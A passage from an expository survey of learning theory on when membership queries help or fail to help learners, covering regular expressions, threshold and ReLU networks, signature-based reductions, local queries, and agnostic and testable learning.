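Angluin and Kharitonov use the same technique for formulas that contain each variable at most three times. For a formula of size at most 6, for example, they replace each input bit with six copies, so that 1101 becomes 111111111111000000111111, and give every occurrence of a variable its own copy. A chain of implications x₁ → x₂ → … → x₆ → x₁ checks that the copies agree. Each copy appears at most once in the rewritten formula and twice in the check. Learners with membership queries can handle formulas in which each variable appears only once, but they fail when variables may appear three times.

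Attias, Reyzin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions*, extended this line of work to the patterns that programmers use to search text. A plain regular expression combines symbols by union, concatenation and repetition. Regular expressions and deterministic automata describe exactly the same languages, but a short expression may need an automaton with exponentially many states. A learner whose time is polynomial in the number of states can therefore still be too slow for expressions. Attias and colleagues compare the main descriptions:

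| Description of the language | Random examples | Membership queries, any distribution | Membership queries, uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton | hard | learnable | learnable |
| Nondeterministic automaton | hard | hard | open |
| Plain regular expression | hard | hard | open |
| Expression with intersection or complement | hard | hard | hard |

The reduction for plain expressions starts from DNF formulas. Each term becomes a pattern with 1 for each unnegated variable, 0 for each negated one, and (0 ∨ 1) for each variable that does not occur. On four variables, (x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₃) becomes 1(0 ∨ 1)01 ∨ (0 ∨ 1)01(0 ∨ 1). A formula with m terms over n variables becomes an expression of length proportional to mn, so plain expressions are at least as hard to learn as DNF formulas.

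The evidence that DNF formulas are hard to learn is for learning from random examples. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) derives it from pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only k bits of a hidden string, where k is a constant. Each example in the proof encodes k randomly chosen positions in the string, and its label is a fixed function of the bits at those positions. A learner that predicts these labels can distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

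A querier could break such a generator. It can look for two choices of positions that have different labels and differ in only one place, where one has i and the other has j. The hidden bits at i and j must then differ. Putting any other position in that place shows which of the two bits it matches, so about n queries reveal nearly the whole string, up to swapping 0 and 1. Attias and colleagues therefore need a second theorem of Angluin and Kharitonov to show that DNF formulas are also hard for queriers. By that theorem, which is based on digital signatures, membership queries do not help in learning DNF formulas if suitable one-way functions exist. The resulting limit holds for expressions of length at most n^ε, for any constant ε > 0.

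This route cannot settle the uniform case, because Jackson's algorithm efficiently learns DNF formulas from membership queries when inputs are uniform. Adding intersection to the expressions allows a different route. The pattern with 1 in position i and (0 ∨ 1) everywhere else represents the variable xᵢ, union represents OR, and intersection represents AND. The expressions can then represent any Boolean formula, so Kharitonov's result for uniform inputs applies. Adding complement instead also works, because union and complement together can express intersection.

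### Threshold circuits and neural networks

A threshold gate, the classical model of a neuron, outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. Angluin and Kharitonov's result for threshold circuits therefore covers networks of such neurons with a constant number of layers. Naor and Reingold strengthened the result by showing that five layers of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions, assuming that Blum integers are hard to factor. Under that assumption, the limit also holds when inputs are drawn uniformly at random.

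Shor's quantum algorithm factors integers efficiently, so a large quantum computer would break all of these factoring-based assumptions. The limit on threshold circuits does not depend on them. Qian (2026) recounts in *Information Loss Is All You Need* that Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram ruled out efficient quantum learners for constant-depth threshold circuits, even with quantum membership queries. Their result assumes that certain noisy linear equations are hard to solve, and no known quantum algorithm solves them efficiently.

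Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), where ReLU(t) is t for positive t and 0 otherwise. Two of them can simulate a threshold gate. If t is a whole number, ReLU(t − θ + 1) − ReLU(t − θ) is 1 when t ≥ θ and 0 otherwise. For a majority of five bits, θ is 3, so a sum of 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0 and a sum of 5 gives 3 − 2 = 1. A threshold circuit with L layers therefore becomes a ReLU network with L hidden layers.

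A ReLU network also accepts fractional inputs, and these could leak information. When the sum is 2.5, the pair of units above outputs 0.5, a value that no query on bits would return. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, blocked this leak with a construction by Daniely and Vardi. Let f be a network that computes a pseudorandom function on bits. The new network first sends each real input through a steep ramp that rounds negative numbers to 0 and positive ones to 1. It then subtracts a penalty, which is large whenever some input falls on the slope of the ramp. For every real vector z, its output is

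F(z) = ReLU(f(sign(z)) − penalty(z)),

where sign(z) is the rounded vector. Everyone knows the penalty function. A single label query to f at sign(z) is thus enough to compute F(z), and querying F at fractional inputs reveals nothing more than querying f at bits.

Chen and colleagues conclude that no efficient learner can bring the mean squared error down to 1/16 on Gaussian test inputs, even if it can query labels at arbitrary real inputs. A learner that did so would contradict the pseudorandomness of f. If its hypothesis were rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1, the result would be wrong only where the original squared error was at least 1/4, which can happen on at most a quarter of the inputs. The rounded hypothesis would therefore predict f correctly about three times in four, apart from the rare inputs with a penalty.

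The construction adds two hidden layers to the depth of the circuit that computes the pseudorandom function. Threshold circuits of depth four can compute pseudorandom functions if the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, about powers in certain algebraic groups, holds, so the theorem applies to networks with six hidden layers. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives an efficient algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. Chen and colleagues link the gap between one and six layers to the longstanding open question in circuit complexity of how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be.

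Without queries, even shallower networks are hard to learn. Chen and colleagues show this for two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs, assuming that learning with rounding is hard. In that problem, the learner must recover a secret from linear measurements that a fixed rule has rounded. Qian proves a similar result for inputs on a uniform grid, based on the worst-case hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in high-dimensional space. In Qian's setting, a number of examples proportional to the length of the secret is enough to determine it, but only by exhaustive search. Qian's functions are weakly pseudorandom, meaning that they look random at random inputs, and the security proof does not cover a learner that chooses its inputs. These theorems therefore leave open whether queries help for networks with two to five hidden layers.

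Even a single neuron can be hard to learn if it runs repeatedly on its own output. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that a threshold neuron can simulate any polynomial-time computation by generating a long sequence bit by bit. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict the neuron's final answers from examples that omit the intermediate bits.

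### One trained network

These theorems are about classes of networks, and none of them shows that a particular trained network is hard to learn. For any fixed network, a learner with that network built in can output it quickly without making any queries. Learning is hard only when one learner must handle many possible targets. In the proofs above, the targets are networks that contain a cryptographic function with a random key, and these may be a tiny fraction of all networks of the same size.

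*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, makes a similar point about networks of threshold units. Without assumptions about the data, such networks can encode cryptographically hard prediction problems, but this does not show that networks used in practice are unlearnable. An assumption about the inputs might be enough to escape the limit in Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem, since ordinary inputs such as photographs are not ciphertexts. It would not be enough for the deep ReLU networks of Chen and colleagues, where the inputs are already Gaussian and the difficulty comes entirely from the weights. Proving that those networks are learnable also requires an assumption about the weights, for instance that training on ordinary data does not produce a keyed pseudorandom function.

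That assumption has some experimental support. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* cites heuristic methods that recover deep networks from queries alone and that worked in tests on networks trained to read handwritten digits. But those results don't guarantee that the methods would work on a network whose designer has built in a keyed function.

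## Queries whose answers the learner could have supplied

A querier gains nothing from the labels of a pseudorandom function because it cannot use them to predict any others. Queries are also useless, for the opposite reason, when the learner can work out every answer in advance. A theorem about this second case shows that a learner without queries can match one with queries on the same class, but it does not establish whether either succeeds.

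### Signed examples

Angluin and Kharitonov used digital signatures to prove such a theorem in the same 1991 paper as their result on decryption. A signature scheme consists of three programs. The key generator produces a secret key and a matching public key. The signing program uses the secret key to compute a signature y for a message x. The verifier uses only the public key to check whether y is a valid signature for x. The scheme is secure if no efficient forger can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after obtaining signatures for other messages of its choice. Secure schemes exist if some one-way function is hard to invert even for polynomial-size circuits.

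The theorem covers several classes, but it is easiest to follow for formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which are ANDs of clauses, where each clause is an OR of literals. The negation of a CNF formula is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), so a learner for one class can learn the other by swapping 0 and 1 in every label.

Let the target be a CNF formula φ on inputs x. Angluin and Kharitonov replace it with a larger CNF formula ψ on longer inputs xyz. The value of ψ is 1 exactly when three conditions hold:

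- φ(x) = 1.
- y is a valid signature for x.
- z is a correct step-by-step record of the verifier accepting x and y.

The record z is necessary because a short CNF formula may be unable to compute the verifier's output, although it can check a finished calculation. Suppose the verifier is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, and z lists the output of every gate. If a gate computes c = a ∧ b, the clauses (¬c ∨ a), (¬c ∨ b) and (c ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b) are all true exactly when the recorded value of c is right. An OR gate also takes three clauses, and a NOT gate takes two, so a verifier with 100,000 gates adds at most about 300,000 short clauses.

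### Why a useful query would be a forgery

Suppose an efficient algorithm Q learns CNF formulas with membership queries. Angluin and Kharitonov use Q to build an algorithm P that learns φ from random examples alone. P generates its own pair of keys, so it can sign anything. It then runs Q to learn ψ and acts as Q's oracle.

When Q requests a random example, P draws a labelled example (x, b) of φ and stores it. P signs x, runs the verifier to get the record z, and gives Q the input xyz with the label b. Because the signature and the record are valid, ψ(xyz) equals φ(x), so the label is correct. P prepares the test input the same way and outputs Q's prediction.

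When Q makes a membership query, P has no oracle for φ to consult. There are three cases:

1. The signature or the record is invalid. Then ψ is 0 whatever φ is, and P answers 0.
2. Both are valid, and x belongs to a stored example. P answers with the stored label.
3. Both are valid, and x is new. P does not know φ(x), so it answers 0 and may be wrong.

The third case is the only one in which a real oracle could have given Q information that P lacked. But to make such a query, Q must produce a valid signature for an x that P has never signed. Q does not have the secret key, so this would be a forgery.

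In the proof, P runs Q with an error limit of 1/8. Suppose P's predictions were wrong with probability above 1/4. With correct answers Q errs at most 1/8 of the time, so the third case would have to occur with probability at least 1/8. A forger could then run Q, send each x to the signing program, and stop when Q produced a signature for a new x. This would succeed with probability at least 1/8, so the scheme would not be secure.

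This forger has no source of labelled examples, so it must make them. Angluin and Kharitonov give it the formula φ and a small circuit that generates inputs from D, as fixed advice for each input length. Circuits can have such advice built in, so the one-way function must be hard to invert even for circuits. The theorem guarantees P's success only on distributions that a polynomial-size circuit can generate, because the forger needs such a circuit to make its examples.

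The limit concerns computing time. Every x has a valid signature, and a learner with unlimited time could find one by trying every possible y. If signatures have 256 bits, there are about 10^77 strings to try.

### An either-or for DNF formulas

It follows that CNF and DNF formulas are either learnable from random examples, at least on the distributions just described, or not learnable even with membership queries. The same holds for depth-two threshold circuits, which may be too shallow for the decryption theorem to apply.

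In 1991 there was little evidence for either alternative, but newer evidence favours the second. Attias and colleagues list three assumptions that each make DNF formulas hard to learn from random examples. One is the assumption about local pseudorandom generators that Daniely and Vardi used. Another is about k-SAT, the problem of satisfying many clauses of k literals at once. It says that no efficient algorithm can certify that typical unsatisfiable random instances have no solution. The third is that a hidden parity function is hard to recover from noisy equations with only a few variables each. By the signature theorem, any one of these assumptions also makes DNF formulas hard to learn with queries.

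Such assumptions can turn out to be false. Servedio recounts that the first proof in this line of work, from 2014, relied on a stronger conjecture about random constraints, which an efficient algorithm soon refuted. The weaker k-SAT assumption that replaced it has not been refuted so far.

Angluin and Kharitonov note that in the signature theorem, unlike the decryption theorem, the learner cannot generate examples for itself, because a fresh input from D carries a valid signature and the learner cannot sign. Queries may therefore still help with DNF formulas on distributions that the learner can sample for itself. They appear to help on the uniform distribution, where the best known algorithms without queries are slower than Jackson's. The signed formula ψ does not prevent learning there, because hardly any random string contains a valid signature, so the constant 0 is almost always right.

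For agnostic learning, Feldman proved the more general result that queries give no speed-up if the learner must handle every distribution (recalled in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, 2025).

### Queries that people can answer

Learners with membership queries often rely on inputs that the distribution D would never produce. Angluin and Kharitonov observe that, under cryptographic assumptions, even deterministic automata become unlearnable if the oracle answers only for strings in a restricted set. A human oracle can impose a similar restriction, because people cannot reliably label inputs unlike anything they know.

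Eric Baum published an algorithm in 1991 that learns neural networks from examples and membership queries. Baum and Lang found that it compared favourably with backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, on artificial targets for which a program could label every query correctly. Backpropagation reached 97% accuracy in less than a day on a target with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units. On targets with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, it was still stuck after 150 hours of computing, with networks that fitted only 90% of the training data.

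In Baum and Lang's 1992 test on handwritten digits, people had to answer the queries. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. The people labelling these images answered very inconsistently, and the attempt failed.

One remedy is to design learners that tolerate bad answers. Angluin and colleagues let the oracle reply "I don't know" to some queries, and the final hypothesis may then label those inputs either way. They give an efficient algorithm that learns monotone DNF formulas using such an oracle and equivalence queries. Its running time grows polynomially with the total length of the strings the oracle cannot label. They also handle false answers for automata and decision trees, since either can be modified to fit a short list of exceptions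 without growing much.

*Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2013) restricts the learner to λ-local queries, those within Hamming distance λ of a training example. At λ = 0 the learner has only its random examples, and at λ = n, the input length, it can query anything. In the paper's example of medical diagnosis, a doctor may make no sense of a patient record that an algorithm has composed from scratch, but can probably judge a real record with a few entries changed. Nearby inputs are also the ones an attacker can produce, and Gourdeau uses the same queries in robust learning.

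### What nearby queries reveal

Even queries at distance 1 can be valuable. If the target is a parity function, flipping a bit changes the label exactly when that bit belongs to the hidden set, so one example and n queries identify the target. The method also works with noisy labels, although learning parities from noisy random examples is notoriously hard. If inputs are uniform and each label is wrong with probability 0.1, comparing an example's label with its neighbour's gives the wrong answer with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. For n = 100, majority votes over 45 examples classify all 100 bits correctly with 99% confidence, using 4,500 queries.

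Awasthi and colleagues also show that, if one-way functions exist, some classes are learnable with 1-local queries but not without them. They take a pseudorandom function f_s with an n-bit key s, divide its inputs into n equal regions, one for each key bit, and add a bit to the front of each input. The label of 0x is f_s(x). The label of 1x is the same if the key bit for x's region is 0, and the opposite if it is 1. Querying an example with its first bit flipped reveals the key bit for its region. For a 128-bit key, about 700 random examples with one query each are enough on average to recover the whole key. Without queries, the labels look random until the learner happens to receive both 0x and 1x for some x.

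Queries farther from the random examples can teach the learner more. In a second class, the target is again pseudorandom, except that the string whose only 1 is in position i has the i-th bit of the key as its label. An unrestricted learner obtains the whole key with n queries. A uniform random input has about n/2 ones, so a learner that can query only at distances much smaller than n from such inputs never reaches those strings.

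For more natural classes, Awasthi and colleagues assume that D is locally smooth, meaning that flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. Their main algorithm learns real-valued polynomials with few terms, such as 5x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃ − x₄. To test whether some term contains a given set of variables, the learner takes an example, queries every setting of those variables, and adds the labels with alternating signs. In an example with x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0, the settings 11, 10, 01 and 00 of x₁ and x₂ have labels 7, 2, 0 and 0. The sum 7 − 2 − 0 + 0 is 5, the coefficient of x₁x₂. The learner enlarges its sets one variable at a time, keeps those whose sums are often non-zero, and then fits the coefficients by regression.

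A set of k variables requires 2^k labels per example, so the learner must keep k, and therefore the query distance, near log n. It loses little by ignoring longer terms, because a product of 20 uniform bits equals 1 on only about one in a million inputs.

Similar methods work for decision trees, which test one bit at a time, with the values so far determining the next bit, and end at a leaf with a label. Awasthi and colleagues show how to learn trees of polynomial size if the bits are independent and none is nearly constant. For DNF formulas under uniform inputs, their algorithm takes time n^(O(log log n)), while a simple method without queries takes n^(O(log n)). At n = 1,000, ignoring the constants in the exponents, their algorithm takes about 10^10 steps and the simple method about 10^30. Jackson's algorithm is faster in theory, but it needs queries far from any example.

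All these algorithms depend on knowing something about D. Bary-Weisberg, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2016) drop that condition in *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* and find that 1-local queries still help in learning DNF formulas with evident examples. An input is evident for a term if it satisfies only that term, and if flipping any one bit either changes the label to 0 or leaves that term as the only one satisfied. They assume that, for each term, at least a fraction 1/n of the inputs that satisfy it are evident.

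The learner flips each bit of a positive example in turn. If the label changes to 0, the bit belongs to the term, and its value in the example shows whether it appears plain or negated. For the target (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃) and the evident input 1100, flipping either of the first two bits changes the label and flipping either of the others does not, so the learner recovers x₁ ∧ x₂. The input 1110 is not evident, because flipping its first bit makes the other term true and the label stays 1. The learner then wrongly proposes x₂ alone as a term. It discards this term when a second sample contains a negative example with x₂ = 1, such as 0100.

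Without queries, learning these formulas is at least as hard as learning decision trees of polynomial size, which researchers conjecture is infeasible. In the proof, every bit of the tree's input appears twice. Each path to a leaf labelled 1 becomes a term that contains both copies of every bit on the path, so flipping a single bit can make a term false but can never make another term true.

### Copies that make nearby answers predictable

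Repeating each bit many more times makes nearby queries useless. Let F be a DNF formula on n bits. Bary-Weisberg and colleagues write each bit n² times in a row, so inputs have N = n³ bits. The new target returns 1 if F returns 1 on the first copies of the n bits, or if any two adjacent copies of the same bit differ. The check for differing copies is a DNF formula with the terms a ∧ ¬b and ¬a ∧ b for each adjacent pair of copies a and b. For n = 10, inputs have 1,000 bits and the check adds 1,980 terms.

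Any two distinct properly copied inputs differ in at least one whole block of n² bits. A query within n² − 1 flips of a training example is therefore either that example, whose label the learner already has, or a string with mismatched copies, whose label is 1. A learner without queries can copy the bits of its own examples, run any algorithm that uses such local queries, and answer every query itself, so it succeeds whenever that algorithm does.

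For n = 10, this covers queries up to 99 flips away, or about N^(2/3), on inputs of N = 1,000 bits. More copies raise the exponent, and Bary-Weisberg and colleagues state the result for distances up to N^0.99, which takes about n^99 copies of each bit. That number is polynomial in n, as the theorem requires, but even for n = 10 the inputs would have 10^100 bits, so the version with the smaller exponent is more informative at realistic sizes.

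Unlike the signature theorem, this argument needs no cryptographic assumption. But it applies only to nearby queries, because a learner with unrestricted queries can choose any x, write out its copies and obtain F(x).

The same contrast explains how automata can be easy to learn with unrestricted queries even though local queries don't help. A small automaton cannot check copies of a whole string, but when the copies of each bit are adjacent, it only has to track the current bit and its position in the block. It can therefore return 1 on every malformed string and otherwise simulate the original automaton. Automata are thus as hard to learn with queries at distance up to N^0.99 as they are from random examples. The result also holds for intersections of halfspaces and for circuits of AND and OR gates with depth two or more.

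Juntas, functions that depend on only a few of their input bits, require a different construction, because a check for mismatched copies would read every bit and the new target would no longer be a junta. For queries at distance λ, Bary-Weisberg and colleagues write each bit 2λ + 1 times and define the target on the majority value of each block. With λ = 2, the input 10 becomes 1111100000. A query such as 1010100000, which is two flips away, has the same majorities and so the same label. The learner can therefore answer every local query with the label of the nearest training example.

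A junta on 10 bits becomes a junta on 50 bits when λ = 2, and its truth table grows from 1,024 rows to about 10^15. This growth is polynomial only if λ is constant, so under the theorem, queries at any constant distance do not help to learn juntas. An algorithm with unrestricted queries, however, can learn a junta on k bits in time polynomial in n and 2^k. For decision trees, the new target is a majority vote of 2λ + 1 copies of the tree, each reading a different copy of the bits. A tree with 100 leaves may grow to a million leaves when λ = 1, and the limit again applies to constant distances.

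Longer distances remain open for these two classes. An efficient algorithm that uses queries at distance (log n)^0.99 would imply an algorithm without queries that is much faster than any known. Bary-Weisberg and colleagues conjecture that, for some constant a > 0, no efficient algorithm works on every distribution even with queries at distance n^a.

Awasthi and colleagues learn decision trees with queries at distance of order log n, but only when the input bits are independent. The bits of the copied inputs are not independent, since each bit determines all its copies. Their distribution is not locally smooth either, because flipping one copy turns an input that D can produce into one with probability zero.

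## Queries when no concept fits the labels

The learners so far could mostly assume that some concept in the class labels every input correctly. This assumption seldom holds for real data, because annotators make mistakes and the true rule may be more complicated than anything in the class. An agnostic learner therefore aims only for an error within ε of opt, the error of the best concept in the class. If the best conjunction is wrong on 10% of inputs and ε = 0.05, the learner's hypothesis may be wrong on at most 15%.

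A learner can still make membership queries when no concept fits the labels, since an oracle can return the label of any input, right or wrong. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie conjectured in 1994 that such queries never help an agnostic learner. Feldman (2009) proved this in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* for learners that must handle every distribution of inputs, but also showed that queries can help a learner that knows the distribution.

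### Answers the learner can invent

Suppose an efficient algorithm Q learns a class agnostically with queries, on every distribution. Feldman builds from it an algorithm P that needs only random examples:

1. P draws a large sample. Whenever an input appears once with label 0 and once with label 1, P sets that pair of examples aside.
2. When Q requests a random example, P picks one of the remaining examples at random.
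3. When Q queries an input in the remaining sample, P returns its label. For any other input, P answers 1.
4. P outputs Q's hypothesis.

The invented answers in step 3 don't invalidate Q's guarantee. Q is solving a proper agnostic problem in which the distribution is uniform over the remaining examples, and the target function matches their labels and is 1 everywhere else. The guarantee covers every distribution and labelling, including these. A hypothesis's error on this problem is the fraction of the remaining examples it gets wrong, so the labels of other inputs don't affect it. Q must therefore find a hypothesis that makes nearly as few mistakes on the remaining examples as the best concept does.

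In the realizable setting, the proof would fail at step 3. The invented target would almost never belong to the concept class, so a learner that assumes it does could return anything.

Setting pairs aside doesn't change which hypothesis is best, because every function gets exactly one example of each contradictory pair wrong. Suppose P draws 1,000 examples and sets aside 100 pairs, and the best concept is wrong on 80 of the remaining 800 examples. If Q's hypothesis is wrong on 100 of the 800, its error rate is 2.5 percentage points higher. With the pairs included, the best concept is wrong on 180 of the 1,000 examples and Q's hypothesis on 200, so the gap is 2 points.

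P runs Q with accuracy ε/2. A large enough sample also ensures that error on the sample is within ε/4 of true error, both for Q's hypothesis and for the best concept. These three losses add up to ε. If Q takes time T(ε, δ), then P takes time

T(ε/2, δ/2) + O((d log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε²),

where d is the VC dimension of the class together with Q's possible hypotheses. If 1,000 bits are enough to describe any of these functions, about 2.2 million examples suffice for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. P's hypotheses have the same form as Q's, so a proper learner stays proper. The proof also covers weaker guarantees, such as an error of at most 2·opt + ε.

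The theorem has consequences even for conjunctions. With perfect labels, n queries identify a monotone conjunction, but Servedio notes that an efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions would yield an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas. For example, if a DNF formula has ten terms and is true on half the inputs, some term is true on at least a tenth of the positive inputs, which is 5% of all inputs. No term is true on a negative input, so that term is a conjunction with error at most 45%. An agnostic learner with ε = 0.025 would therefore reach an error of at most 47.5%, slightly better than guessing. Boosting, a standard method that reruns a weak learner on reweighted examples, turns this small advantage into high accuracy.

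By Feldman's theorem, the conclusion would still hold for random examples alone even if the agnostic learner used queries. Evidence that DNF formulas are hard to learn is therefore also evidence that conjunctions are hard to learn agnostically with queries, if the learner must handle every distribution. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) make the same observation about halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on, in *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries*. The known hardness results for learning halfspaces agnostically on arbitrary distributions still hold when the learner has queries.

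### A key that survives corrupted labels

Feldman's other theorem concerns uniform inputs. If one-way functions exist, an efficient algorithm with queries can agnostically learn some class that no efficient algorithm given only random examples can predict noticeably better than guessing, even when the labels are perfect.

Awasthi and colleagues hid the key of a pseudorandom function in the labels of a few inputs, where a querier can find it. This works when the labels are perfect but fails in the agnostic setting. If someone scrambles those few labels, the querier can no longer find the key, even though the concept still fits almost every input and opt is therefore close to 0.

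The encoding of the key must therefore cover nearly the whole input space. Suppose it covers 80% of the inputs and someone replaces all the labels there with coin tosses. The concept is then wrong only on half of that 80%, so opt is 40%. An efficient learner without the key can do no better than 50% error, so it cannot meet the agnostic requirement for any ε below 0.1. In general, the encoding must cover at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of the inputs.

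The encoded message must also be decodable when nearly half of its bits are wrong. A list-decodable code turns a short message into a long string. Even from a badly corrupted copy of the string, a decoder can recover a short list of candidates that includes the message. In the Hadamard code, the message picks out a set of bit positions, and the string lists the parity of the bits in those positions for every n-bit input. The string has 2^n bits, but an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin decodes it with polynomially many queries. The list is short because few parity functions can fit the same labels well. At most 25 can agree with a given labelling on 60% or more of the inputs.

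Random examples would also reveal an ordinary Hadamard codeword, so Feldman masks it. Each input consists of two strings, z and x, and its label is the parity bit for x, flipped if a pseudorandom function of z is 1. In a random sample, z almost never repeats. If z has 128 bits, the probability that any two of a million examples share the same z is about 10^(−27). Each parity bit therefore has its own pseudorandom mask, and the labels look like coin tosses. A querier can hold z fixed and vary x, which keeps the mask constant, so the labels give either the codeword or the codeword with every bit flipped.

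The learner still needs the key of the masking function to predict labels at other values of z. Encoding that key under its own mask might make the mask insecure. Feldman instead divides the inputs into p equal parts, gives each part its own masking key, and encodes in each part the keys of all earlier parts.

The learner looks for the last part in which the best concept still fits the labels noticeably better than guessing. It decodes the earlier keys from that part, uses them to predict the earlier parts, and predicts a constant on the rest. In the parts after the decoded one, even the best concept is little better than guessing, so the learner loses almost nothing there. It doesn't have the key for the decoded part, so it may lose up to half of that part. With 20 parts, this lowers its accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The number of parts limits the accuracy, so for a given class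 the theorem applies only when ε is at least 1/p.

The two theorems do not conflict, as we can see when P runs this learner. For nearly every z, P's sample contains at most one x. When the learner fixes z and varies x, P therefore has to generate almost all the answers itself, and it always generates 1. The learner then decodes the empty set of positions, which reveals nothing about the keys. This does not violate the learner's guarantee, which covers only uniform inputs, because P supplies inputs from a distribution concentrated on its own sample. Queries can thus help a learner that has enough information about either the labels or the inputs, while the impossibility result applies to a learner that lacks both kinds of information.

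### Known distributions and natural classes

Feldman's class is artificial, but parity functions give the same separation under a stronger assumption. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm learns parities agnostically in polynomial time with uniform inputs and queries. Learning them agnostically from random examples is as hard as learning parities with random noise, and the best algorithm Feldman cites takes time 2^(O(n/log n)). For n = 1,000, this is about 10^30 steps, ignoring the constant.

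Feldman asked for a similar result about a natural class such as halfspaces, and Diakonikolas and colleagues proved one for Gaussian inputs in d dimensions. Their learner uses queries to estimate how a smoothed version of the labels changes around various points. It uses these estimates to find the few directions in which the labels vary most, then fits a polynomial in those directions only. Its running time is a polynomial in d multiplied by 2^(poly(1/ε)), whereas learning from examples takes d^(poly(1/ε)) under standard cryptographic assumptions. If d = 1,000 and both exponents were 10, d^10 would be 10^30, while the factor 2^10 in the learner's running time would be about 1,000.

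Agnostic query learners do not always need to know the distribution exactly. Karchmer (2023), in *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings*, gives such learners for circuits with fewer than n gates, where each gate applies an arbitrary rule to the value of a low-degree polynomial. They work whenever the input divides into a few independent blocks of equal size, even if the distribution within each block is arbitrary and unknown. The gain is modest, with the time falling from 2^n to roughly 2^(n/2) for polynomials of degree 1. Karchmer points out that if these learners could handle arbitrary distributions, Feldman's theorem would make their queries unnecessary.

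### Learners that may reject the data

A learner designed for uniform inputs has no guarantee if the inputs are not uniform, and checking for uniformity first can take too many samples to be practical. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, recall that testing whether n-bit strings are uniform takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples. For n = 100, this is about 10^15.

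Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed a check that is often feasible because it only has to protect the learner's output. In their framework, testable learning, the learner either outputs a hypothesis or rejects the data. With high probability, it must satisfy two conditions:

- Soundness: if it outputs a hypothesis, the error is at most opt + ε, whatever the distribution of inputs.
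- Completeness: if the inputs do have the assumed distribution, it does not reject.

Such a learner can ignore departures from the assumption if they don't affect its hypothesis. For halfspaces, for example, testable learners compare simple averages of the data with the values expected under the assumed distribution. If the averages match those values, the learners fit a polynomial to the labels.

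In *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, Lange and Qiao proved that if a testable learner with queries can learn a class on some distribution in time t, then an agnostic learner can learn the same class on the same distribution from random examples in time polynomial in t. Queries can therefore give a testable learner at most a polynomial advantage in running time over agnostic learning from examples. The proof uses an intermediate problem called refutation.

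### Structure or noise

A refutation algorithm receives m labelled examples. It should output "structure" if some concept in the class fits the labels noticeably better than chance, and "noise" if the labels are coin tosses. It must be right with probability at least 2/3 in each case. Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, proved that refuting a class on a given distribution is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to learning it agnostically from examples on that distribution.

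A learner can easily be turned into a refuter by training it on half the examples and testing its hypothesis on the other half. If the labels are coin tosses, about half of the predictions in the test will be wrong.

The converse is less obvious, since a refuter outputs one word and no hypothesis. Kothari and Livni start with m examples that have structure and replace their labels with coin tosses, one at a time. The probability that the refuter answers "structure" falls from at least 2/3 to at most 1/3 over the m replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 1/(3m) or more. In that position, the true label makes "structure" more likely than a random label does. To predict the label of a new input, the learner puts the input in that position, tries both labels, and favours the one that makes "structure" more likely.

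With m = 1,000, the advantage over guessing may be only about 1/3,000, but boosting can increase it. Kothari and Livni use a form of boosting that changes the labels but not the distribution of inputs, so the result holds for each distribution separately. If the refuter takes time T, the resulting learner takes time of order T·m²/ε² and uses about m³/ε² examples.

### Random answers to every query

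Lange and Qiao show how to build a refuter from a testable learner A that uses queries. In the simplest case, the inputs are uniform, the concepts are 1 on exactly half of all inputs, and the labels are either coin tosses or a perfect match for some concept g. The refuter has only labelled examples (x, y), so it must invent answers to A's queries. It proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses a random function f by tossing a coin for f(x) whenever it first needs that value, and it remembers the result.
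2. It keeps the examples in which y equals f(x), about half of them, and discards the others.
3. It gives A some of the kept examples and answers every query with the value of f.
4. If A rejects, it outputs "structure". If A returns a hypothesis, it tests this on the kept examples that A has not seen, and outputs "structure" if the error is at most 10% and "noise" otherwise.

Suppose the original labels are coin tosses. Each example then survives step 2 with probability 1/2, regardless of its input, so the kept inputs are still uniform. By completeness, A should not reject. But the target is a random function, so A can only guess the labels of inputs it has neither seen nor queried. On 200 test examples it will make about 100 mistakes, and the chance of 20 or fewer is below 10^(−31), so the refuter outputs "noise".

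Suppose the labels come from the concept g. The kept inputs are those on which f and g agree, so g predicts f perfectly on them and opt is 0. These inputs fill only about half of the input space, so A may detect that they are not uniform and reject. If A does not reject, soundness guarantees that its error is at most ε. In both cases, the refuter outputs "structure".

This proof uses the information a testable learner gives by rejecting. It would fail for an ordinary learner that assumes uniform inputs, because such a learner guarantees nothing on the half of the input space where f and g agree and could return a useless hypothesis in both cases.

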